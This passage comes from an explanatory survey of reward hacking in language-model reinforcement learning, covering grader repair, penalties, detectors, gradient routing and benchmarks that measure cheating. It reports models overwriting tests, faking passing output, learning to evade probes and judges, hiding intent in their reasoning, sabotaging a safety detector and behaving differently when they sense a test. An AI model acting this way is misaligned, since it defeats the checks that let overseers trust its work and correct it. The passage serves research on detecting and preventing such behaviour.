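| Point in training | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| Checkpoint 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| Checkpoint 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Checkpoint 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Checkpoint 76 | 140% | 35% |

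At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the measured exploits came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had mostly exploited the graders by accident, and the donor's openings rarely covered accidental exploits. By checkpoint 44 the share had fallen to 16.7%. At checkpoint 76 the estimate was 140%, an impossible rate, which shows how much a few heavily weighted attempts can distort the result. A designer therefore cannot use a tiny estimate as evidence that a training run is safe.

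The trend in the estimates was more useful. From the first few checkpoints, it separated all six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10% from all ten in which it did not. But this was an easy test. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, and the model that did cheat had learned from examples instead of rewards. The method also covers only the types of exploit that the designer has already put into the donor's training. EleutherAI has not yet shown that the method can predict which exploits will emerge within a single run of reinforcement learning.

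## Fixing, discarding or penalising an exploit once it is found

Once someone has found an exploit, the designer can repair the grader so that the exploit no longer passes, drop the attempts that use it from training, subtract a penalty from their reward, or reward the task in a different way. Repairing the grader closes the loophole for every later attempt. Dropping or penalising attempts leaves it open, so the designer depends on a detector to recognise each attempt that uses it.

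Suppose a coding task pays 0.5 points for code that runs and 3 more for passing the tests, and an exploit fakes the pass.

| Response | Reward for the exploit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | Same as an honest success |
| Repair the grader | 0.5 | Same as an honest failure |
| Drop the attempt | – | Training ignores it |
| Subtract 3 | 0.5 | Same as an honest failure |
| Subtract 4 | −0.5 | Below an honest failure |

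Only the larger deduction puts the exploit below an honest failure, and only when the detector catches it.

### An experiment with one loophole

In late 2025, researchers used this reward to compare several ways of responding to an exploit on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The grader checked each solution by calling a test function, which the prompt named. The model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with the same name, but the prompt didn't mention this.

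Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of attempts. With no intervention, it discovered the loophole in every run, after about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, it cheated on 79% of the test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

The researchers then tried either subtracting 3 points from flagged attempts or screening those attempts out, running each version three times. When the detector was perfect, cheating ended at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this higher solve rate and could not fully explain it.

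Some cheating developed even with perfect screening. Correct solutions that also replaced the test function did not count as cheating, so they stayed in the training data. The model therefore replaced the function more often, although training never rewarded a wrong solution for doing so.

To imitate worse detectors, the researchers randomly reversed some of the perfect detector's results, reducing its accuracy to 90% or 70%. With these detectors, penalties prevented more cheating than screening but hurt coding more. Across all the detectors tested, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties at the same detector accuracy. GRPO gives one reward to the whole answer, so a false alarm discourages sound code under a penalty but only loses an example under screening.

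In one run, screening failed in a different way, even though the detector removed more than half of the attempts. Honest successes were rare, so the few exploits it missed accounted for a large share of the remaining reward, and cheating became the dominant behaviour within a few training steps.

The penalty failed in one of the three runs with the 90% detector. The exploit earned a reward of 0.5 when the detector caught it and 3.5 when the detector missed it, so its average reward was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would lower this average to −0.1, but they expected the larger penalty to do more harm to honest work that the detector flagged by mistake.

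Designers can also discard exploits before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it submits both its solution and the test that checks it. The model first learned from example answers, some of which contained cheating. When the researchers removed the cheating examples, cheating stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning. Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning also preserved honest performance, and the effect carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a collection of such problems, larger penalties cut the cheating rate from 38% to 15%. All these interventions relied on some access to the true reward or to correct labels for cheating, which a designer may not have.

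### When the policy adapts to the detector

A policy can't learn anything from a detector's mistakes if they are random. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing random errors with the errors of two realistic detectors. They used the same loophole and model, with ten runs per method. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. The other was a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, acting as a judge.

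Most runs with either realistic detector still ended in cheating. Simulated detectors with the same or lower accuracy prevented it at least as well and left the policy better at coding. With the 90% simulated detector, the exploit again averaged 0.8 points. By the time cheating usually began, the policy solved about 35% of its problems, so an honest attempt averaged about 1.25 points even after false alarms. Honest attempts therefore scored higher on average, though not on problems the policy could not solve.

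The judge's errors followed patterns that the policy could learn. In runs without a detector, 5% of exploits had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs with the judge. The share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge slightly more likely to miss an exploit. Some answers printed "All tests passed!" after replacing the tests.

The policy got past the probe in two stages. It first used exploits that the probe could not recognise from the start. Later, once cheating was common, the policy's internal activity changed so that the probe scored the same text as less suspicious. This happened even though the policy received only the reward and had no access to the probe's workings.

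In the smaller 2025 experiment, by contrast, a penalty from a probe prevented cheating in all three runs. The training data probably explains much of the difference. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of this loophole and close variants, while Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other kinds of data. When they trained a probe on exploits from three of their own runs, it also suppressed cheating. But a designer who can collect hundreds of examples of one exploit can usually fix the grader too.

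Using a stronger judge also helped. Four judges were similarly accurate on a fixed test before training, but the accuracy of the more capable ones fell less as the policy changed. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems by the end, compared with 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was the judge. But testing a policy with a different judge afterwards is an unreliable safeguard. In three training runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43 points, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points.

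Light or infrequent penalties did not stop cheating, while heavy ones suppressed it but made passing the detector a larger part of the reward. In the heaviest version, where the penalty rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers that received low probe scores. Screening with a probe prevented the change in internal activity, but the policy still cheated in ways the probe had never detected.

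Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The exploit therefore earned less than success but more than an honest mistake, and training made the chatbot agree with patients more often. Better detectors, lower thresholds for flagging and easier questions cut that behaviour by 22 to 23 points, back to the level of a model trained on a sound reward. In the other task, a policy rewarded for the number of facts in short biographies began to invent them. An improved judge removed this behaviour, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9 points.

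### Penalising what a model thinks

The reasoning a language model writes before its answer often reveals a plan to cheat, so a detector that reads it can catch exploits that look innocent in the final code. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising such reasoning during training could teach the model to hide its intent rather than stop cheating.

After this kind of training, clean reasoning is no longer good evidence of honest work. The designer has lost a way to find exploits and a way to discourage them, and fewer flags may only mean that the model has stopped describing what it does. Wong and colleagues cite later work suggesting that penalties based on the output alone may also make reasoning less revealing. Their experiments do not test this, because their models wrote no reasoning before answering.

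### What else a policy learns from cheating

Penalties and repairs aim to stop the exploit, but another concern is what a policy learns from an exploit that nobody catches. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real models.

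The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse on unrelated tests. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to follow safety rules. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misconduct. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow behaviour to broad misconduct.

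Preventing the cheating, for example with a penalty from a perfect detector, also prevented the misbehaviour from spreading. Ordinary safety training on conversations only partly worked, because the model then behaved well in chat but not in programming tasks. More varied safety training worked better.

A strict warning against cheating in the training prompt increased the wider misconduct, while a prompt that permitted cheating greatly reduced it, although the model still cheated. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats despite a warning also learns to defy its instructions. If the prompt permits cheating, the model breaks no rule by doing so and is less likely to associate it with other misconduct. Permitting cheating during training is called inoculation prompting, and developers remove the permission once training is over. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses it when training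 Claude, as a backstop against exploits that nobody has noticed.

Later experiments give mixed evidence on how general these results are. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main findings on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to get past them. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios, but models trained with a permissive prompt, or in an environment with the loopholes closed, did not.

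Researchers also tried to convey permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning, by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was therefore a poor guide to how learning to do it would change the model. Permission in the prompt still worked on models trained on the documents, although one of the permissive prompts worked unreliably.

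Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, found a weaker effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open-weight models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but misconduct rose unevenly. One small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but showed much less misconduct on the other tests. In another setting, the largest GPT-OSS model became better behaved. Permissive prompts brought no clear benefit, though the researchers tested each prompt in only one run on one model.

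Another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of programming environments without giving them any hints. Both models learned many exploits and used some of them in unfamiliar tasks, but they scored about zero on nearly all the tests of wider misconduct. This remained true when the team added an extreme warning against cheating partway through training. That result conflicts with the effect of warnings in the Anthropic study.

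The disagreement could come from differences between the models, the variety of the exploits, or the hints themselves. A hint or document that describes several tricks as "reward hacking" may lead the model to treat them as one kind of wrongdoing, whereas a model that discovers the tricks one by one may only learn a set of techniques. None of these experiments isolates that cause. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that tests can also miss the spread, because common interventions can hide the misconduct until something in the context triggers it.

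Permissive prompts are also a weak remedy for the exploit. In the late-2025 experiment, after the researchers removed the permissive prompt used in training, some models rarely cheated and others cheated almost all the time. The most protective wording also harmed coding the most. In *Countdown-Code*, penalties and clean examples preserved honest performance better than permissive prompts did.

### Confining the exploit to removable parameters

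Gradient routing controls which parameters learn the exploit, so that a developer can delete those parameters afterwards, whereas the methods above all try to control whether the policy learns it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two small sets of neurons to an existing model, one to keep and one to discard, and leave the original parameters unchanged.

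1. **Attempt.** The policy works on the task with both sets switched on, and the grader scores it as usual.
2. **Route.** If the detector does not flag the attempt, both sets learn from it. If the detector flags it, only the discard set learns from it, at double strength.
3. **Anchor.** In parallel, the policy practises with only the keep set switched on, usually on tasks without the loophole, so that this set learns to work alone.
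4. **Remove.** After training, the developer deletes the discard set.

The detector never changes the reward, so evading it earns the policy no extra reward. Ideally, the discard set also absorbs exploits that the detector misses.

Ward and colleagues tested penalising a detected exploit on Qwen3-8B, using the number game from *Countdown-Code*. Their detector recognised only one exploit, submitting a test that always passes. With a penalty, the model stopped using that exploit and instead learned to delete the rule that each number can appear only once, which it did in about 26% of attempts. The detector did not recognise this second exploit, so it would have reported no cheating. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

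With gradient routing, the model used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the discard set, all cheating fell to nearly zero. On a version of the game that allows no cheating, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. When they instead trained both sets on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so the routing accounted for most of the improvement.

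Penalising a detected exploit can push a model towards exploits the detector misses, as one small experiment showed. A model earned 1 point for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The detector recognised every word except "indeed". After training with a penalty, the model used "indeed" in its answers, for example saying that a banana is indeed yellow.

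The success on the number game came partly because the policy was already earning full reward from the exploit that the detector recognised, so it had little to gain from finding others. A penalty removes that reward, and the policy can then gain by finding other exploits.

Routing may also discard parameters that help with the honest task. If the policy cheats on every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. The researchers also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, and detectors with simple blind spots, so the results do not show how often routing would beat a penalty in practice. Ward and colleagues say the choice depends on the risk that the policy will evade the detector, since a penalty often teaches the task better. A developer with several detectors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

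### Reading a shortcut from the model's activity

Another approach lowers the reward when a model's internal activity suggests that it is taking a shortcut. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none involving code, that differed mainly in whether the speaker was gaming a measure. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the second describes fixing it. They averaged the difference in a model's activity over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and kept the other 20 to test it.

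They then let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, overwrite the tests while training on LeetCode problems. For each attempt they measured how far the activity lay along the shortcut direction, compared with other attempts at the same problem. If this score *z* was above average, the method changed the reward *r* to

$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr)$$

where σ turns *z* into a number between 0.5 and 1, and α sets the strength. The change happens before GRPO calculates advantages.

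This penalises an exploit only if α is large enough. For an exploit with a reward of 3.5 points and *z* = 1, σ(*z*) is about 0.73. With α = 1, the reward falls to 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for code that runs but fails the tests. With α = 2, it falls to −1.62. When Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2 on Phi-4-mini, cheating fell from 84.0% to 24.9%, and further increases made little difference.

| Model and method | Cheated | Solved honestly |
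|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, penalty from a model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no intervention | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, penalty from a model judge | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, shortcut score | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers measured cheating with the tests open to changes, and honest solutions with the tests protected. The shortcut score did better than the judge on both measures, but a lot of cheating remained. The score is also a kind of probe, and Wong and colleagues' results suggest that a policy could learn to change the activity it measures. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely moved during training without the method, but a policy might still learn to evade the score once training penalises high values.

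Wu and Tang's training records also help explain when policies turn to exploits. At first the models rewrote the tests badly, with checks that their own solutions could not pass. After about ten steps they mostly stopped and tried to solve the problems. They rarely succeeded, though, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, the return to cheating came sooner.

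Wong and colleagues saw the same effect of difficulty. Without any detector, all their runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on an easier set. The runs that cheated on the easier set began about 70 steps later. A designer who cannot yet close a loophole can therefore make cheating less likely by starting with problems that the policy can often solve.

### Adding checks to the reward

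A designer can also make the reward check more of what the task requires. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in stages for models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. The simplest reward scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. The next version also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third also used keyword matching to add points for mentioning things in the image and deduct points for mentioning things that were not there.

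A much larger model then judged how many answers exploited the reward.

| Model size (parameters) | Form only | With answer check | With answer and image checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer reduced reward hacking at every model size. Adding a keyword-based image check increased it again, because a model could earn the extra points by naming likely objects without using the image properly. The increase was larger on ambiguous questions, where the smallest model's reward hacking rate was 36.7% with the image check and 30.6% without it.

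In a separate test on questions about charts, a language model given the image checked the evidence instead. Adding this check lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that an extra check helps only if it is reliable. However, the task changed along with the checker, which weakens the comparison. The same model also supplied the reward for evidence and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect the policy learning to produce what that model scores highly.

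One proposed fix is to make the evidence check a condition for earning reward, instead of a source of extra points. Extra points reward a convincing description even when the answer is wrong. A condition removes that incentive, although an unreliable check would also reject correct answers.

### Training an auditor

Some tasks, such as auditing a language model, have no reference answer to check. The auditor is also a language model, and it questions the other model over many turns to find behaviour its developers did not intend. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes work at Anthropic to train Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to audit better. Rewarding an auditor for finding real problems can also encourage it to invent false ones.

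They first tried two rewards that score each investigation on its own. One was a score from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, for how concerning the target model's behaviour appeared. With ordinary production models as targets, the auditor learned to produce alarming findings, mostly by pressing the target until it confessed to something, and many of its investigations failed.

For the other reward, the researchers planted a hidden behaviour in each target through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The auditor then received a pass or fail based on this known fact. It still exploited the reward, becoming aggressive and manipulative and stating conclusions that its investigation had not established.

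They then changed the reward so that a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and decided which was better. This was harder to exploit, plausibly because a target that readily says alarming things gives neither investigation an advantage. The judge can also see when one auditor has run a proper test and the other has only asserted a result. But a comparison still favours the better of two poor investigations, and a judge with a consistent bias will reward that bias every time.

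Rosu and Wang found that comparison alone did not keep false alarms rare. They also needed targets with no planted behaviour, on which a report of hidden misconduct is a mistake. If every target hides something, an auditor that always reports a problem is always right that one exists. In the best version, half of each training batch consisted of these harmless targets.

The table compares that version with Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. Higher scores are better.

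| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the audit | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism score had risen from 4.6, although the training did not reward realism separately. It matched Opus 4.6 overall, and the improvement carried over to harder targets whose hidden behaviours came from training instead of a prompt.

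To see how the auditors had changed, Rosu and Wang used a language model to summarise the strategy in 81,000 investigations and grouped the summaries into 14 types. The best auditor had shifted towards controlled experiments, in which it varied one scenario at a time and compared the target's answers. The auditors that hacked their rewards showed more manipulation, forced confessions and outright failures. Examining strategies this way can reveal an exploit that researchers would miss if they looked only at a rising score.

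### When to repair the grader

Repair is usually the best choice when the flaw is in code that the designer controls. It needs no detector during training, so the policy has nothing to evade. Wu and Tang concede that restricting a model's access to the tests is generally simpler than their own method, and their results support this. Phi-4-mini trained without that access solved 15.2% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 12.0% under the shortcut score. When the researchers later gave it access, it cheated on only 2.5% of problems. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, closing the loopholes also prevented the wider misconduct. Wong and colleagues, who study detectors, write that monitoring "is not a substitute for careful environment design".

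Repairing a grader only removes the reward for the exploit, so a policy that cannot solve a problem may keep trying to cheat until it finds another flaw. A designer can add a penalty for actions that have no honest use in the task, such as overwriting a protected test file. Software can detect these actions directly, so the penalty would cause few false alarms. The experiments with hacker-fixer loops showed that other repairs can reject honest solutions, so a designer has to test them on honest work as well.

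The number of errors a repair removes is a poor measure of its value. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) made a grader accept certain wrong answers and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied a related problem by training policies on graders that accepted too much, while an exact grader scored every attempt without affecting the training. Training on the loose grader it studied most closely lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and another kind of loose grader did more damage.

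Sometimes a grader can't be repaired because it lacks the information it needs. If one agent copies the official fix from a project's history and another works it out independently, their code may be identical, and a grader that checks only the code can't tell them apart. A record of what each agent read might distinguish them, so a designer should look for more evidence before giving up on a repair. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out conditions under which nothing available during training distinguishes a correct answer from an exploit. A penalty can't help in those cases either, because its detector has the same information as the grader.

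Other tasks depend on judgement, such as whether a biography is good or an audit is thorough. A designer can improve the judge or compare answers in pairs, but cannot rule out exploits with a simple code change. Some exploits also remain undiscovered, and Anthropic notes that better oversight can be difficult or expensive. If the designer knows that a task can be exploited and cannot fix it, the safest course is to leave the task out of training. If the task is too useful to drop, a permissive prompt may limit what else the policy learns from cheating on it, though experimental results are mixed on how well this works.

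## Measuring exploits in trained models

Developers and outside evaluators also test finished models to see how often they cheat. The results are only indirect evidence about the reward function. A model may not use an exploit because the reward function penalised it, because the model never encountered it in training, or because the model detects that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour to suit the testers.

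Later training can also hide behaviour that a model learned from its reward, so testing only the released model can miss it. An OpenAI post from March 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, follows the company's o3 model through training. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts late in its reinforcement learning for capability, and in 0.7% by the time OpenAI released it.

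Models can cheat even when their reward isn't faulty, so cheating alone doesn't show a flaw in the reward. Users still need to know how often a model cheats, whatever the cause, and a developer who changes a reward can compare models from before and after the change.

The tester also has to recognise cheating. People read trajectories slowly, and language models that judge trajectories make mistakes. Researchers have therefore planted exploits that software can monitor, set tasks that can be passed only by cheating, and collected labelled trajectories to test detectors.

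### Planted exploits

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built opportunities to cheat into text-based games. In Wordle, for example, the agent could look through a set of files, one of which contained the answer. The software around the game flagged the agent if it opened that file, so nobody had to judge its behaviour afterwards. Other games had a bug in their code, or a file that revealed or changed the opponent's instructions.

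Across 21 games, 12 models had average exploit rates between 8.5% and 28.5%, but a model's rate for one exploit poorly predicted its rate for another. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the hidden solution in 56.3% of trials and never edited an opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of trials. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row, they often needed several games to discover the solution file, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

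*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. A script gave each task an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and installed a monitor that logged every attempt to read or write those files. The researchers ran five models on every task, both without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of runs in which the monitor recorded an access.

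| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | "Avoid information leaks" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

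Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic, because designers usually don't know which exploits exist. The warning roughly halved the exploit rate for four models, but Gemini's rate rose. In one run, Gemini's reasoning addressed whether the planted solution was an exploit and concluded that using it was legitimate. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder but ran the scripts inside it, with the rationale that running them was not reading them.

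The monitor shows that an agent opened a file, which does not necessarily mean it cheated. The notice in the folder describes the contents but does not forbid reading them, so an agent that was not warned broke no explicit rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so and offered to redo the work without them. The benchmark counts this run the same as one in which an agent secretly copies the solution.

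The monitor also misses any exploit that the researchers did not plant, such as the kinds of flaws that Wang and colleagues' BenchJack looks for, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. A model may also have a clean record only because it did not find the folder.

Under the general warning, half of the first accesses to the folder came in the first quarter of a run. Models opened it more often on harder tasks, but usually without first making a long honest attempt.

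### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. In one version, a single test expected a wrong answer, such as 3 instead of 2. In another, two tests required different results from the same input. The instructions told the agent to follow the written task and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. To confirm this for the repair tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered task that the official fix or an unchanged program could still pass.

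On an impossible task, an agent can only use an exploit or fail honestly. A model trained on a reward that scores exploits below success, but not below honest failure, may behave well on easy tasks and still cheat on impossible ones.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer, but on only 2.9% of the corresponding tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. Replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on similar SWE-bench tasks.

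Offering agents a clear way to give up helped more on those tasks. When they could enter a command that flagged the task for a person and ended the run, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The experiment did not alter any rewards, but the result supports giving models an acceptable alternative to faking success.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also hurt performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved that performance. Read-only tests worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but GPT-5 and o3 also cheated in other ways, such as returning objects that compared as equal to whatever the test expected.

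### Cheating when an honest solution exists

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer jobs that an agent could complete honestly. One job was to search a 50-megabyte log for matching entries, which took about eight steps to do honestly. In one run, o3 looked through the task's folders, found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. A program classified the runs from records of the agents' commands and files. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

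Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

This is good evidence that the later training made the difference, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differed in everything after the initial training. Nor does it show that R1-Zero was rewarded for cheating during training. The samples were also modest. If each task in a chain of linked tasks counts separately, each model faced 180 tasks, and the two rates correspond to 1 exploit and 25.

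Simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to a file of precomputed answers, cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without reducing success on the tasks. A low exploit rate can therefore result from a secure environment as well as from an honest model. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a test made up of easy tasks can understate how often a model cheats.

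### Testing the detectors

Most measurements outside these purpose-built environments depend on a detector, and researchers need labelled examples to test it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a collection of 517 coding trajectories. Of these, 249 are honest and the rest contain exploits from 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, instructed to make the exploits subtle and gradual. Three software engineers then reviewed them for realism and correct labels, and accepted about 81%.

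The researchers tested language models as detectors, giving them either one trajectory or a group of up to ten, some honest and some not. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups. Comparison probably helps because honest attempts show what normal work looks like. Detectors did better when a group contained more honest attempts. GRPO already produces groups of attempts at the same task, so a developer could use this method in training, though it would help least once most attempts in a group involved cheating.

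These scores are not the share of exploits that the detector caught. They are macro F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of exploits that the detector finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The macro version calculates this once for exploits and once for honest trajectories, then averages the two. Random guessing on TRACE's mix would score about 50%. A detector with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught one exploit in eight, and 63% if it caught about 35%. Other combinations of detection rate and false-alarm rate give the same scores, so a designer setting a penalty needs both rates separately.

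Detectors also do much better on some exploits than on others. In TRACE, detectors had more trouble with exploits that depend on what the code means than with those visible in its form. On *ImpossibleBench*, language models caught 86–89% of the cheating on programming puzzles but only 42–65% on the more complex repair tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which agents can hard-code answers or edit the test files, found that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that extra hidden tests added little. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) provides 3,632 harder exploit trajectories from 331 environments in real benchmarks. It includes versions stripped of what the agent wrote about its plans, so researchers can test how much a detector relies on that text.

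### Warnings during training

A developer would rather notice an exploit while a model is still in training. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, presented in the Findings of ACL 2026, describes the Evaluator Stress Test for models that train on a judge's scores. A program changes an answer's layout while keeping its content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and the judge scores it again. The program also rewords or condenses the content while keeping the layout. If Δ_format and Δ_content are the average drops in score, the test calculates

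$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high value suggests that the answer owes its score mainly to its layout.

In one example, a judge gave two summaries 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, while people gave them 5.1 and 7.9. For the second summary, which people rated higher, changing the layout lowered the score by 0.08 and rewording the content lowered it by 0.15, so *G* was about 0.35. For the first, changing the layout lowered the score by 0.31 and rewording the content raised it by 0.12, so *G* was above 1.

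The full system also tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human ratings. In a run with GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first saved version of the model to 0.61 at the tenth, and the system raised an alarm at the fourth. Across the experiments, alarms typically came three saved versions before people noticed a decline in quality.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the system found 78.6% of the answers that people had labelled as gaming, and 74.2% of its alarms were correct. That is accurate enough to tell a developer when to look more closely, but the share of correct alarms fell to 65.9% against attackers who knew how the test worked. In simulated environments such as Atari games, a version that altered exploitable features like the physics found 81.7% of the exploits.

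### When a model works out what the grader wants

A model can also behave well in a test because it has guessed what the test rewards. In a March post, OpenAI examined part of o3's reinforcement learning for capability, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight also increased in capability tests, and in at least one environment it did so while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in training stayed very low throughout, so counting exploits would not have revealed the change.

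Written reasoning is an incomplete measure, particularly because penalties can teach a model to hide its intent. In a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues instead tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants.

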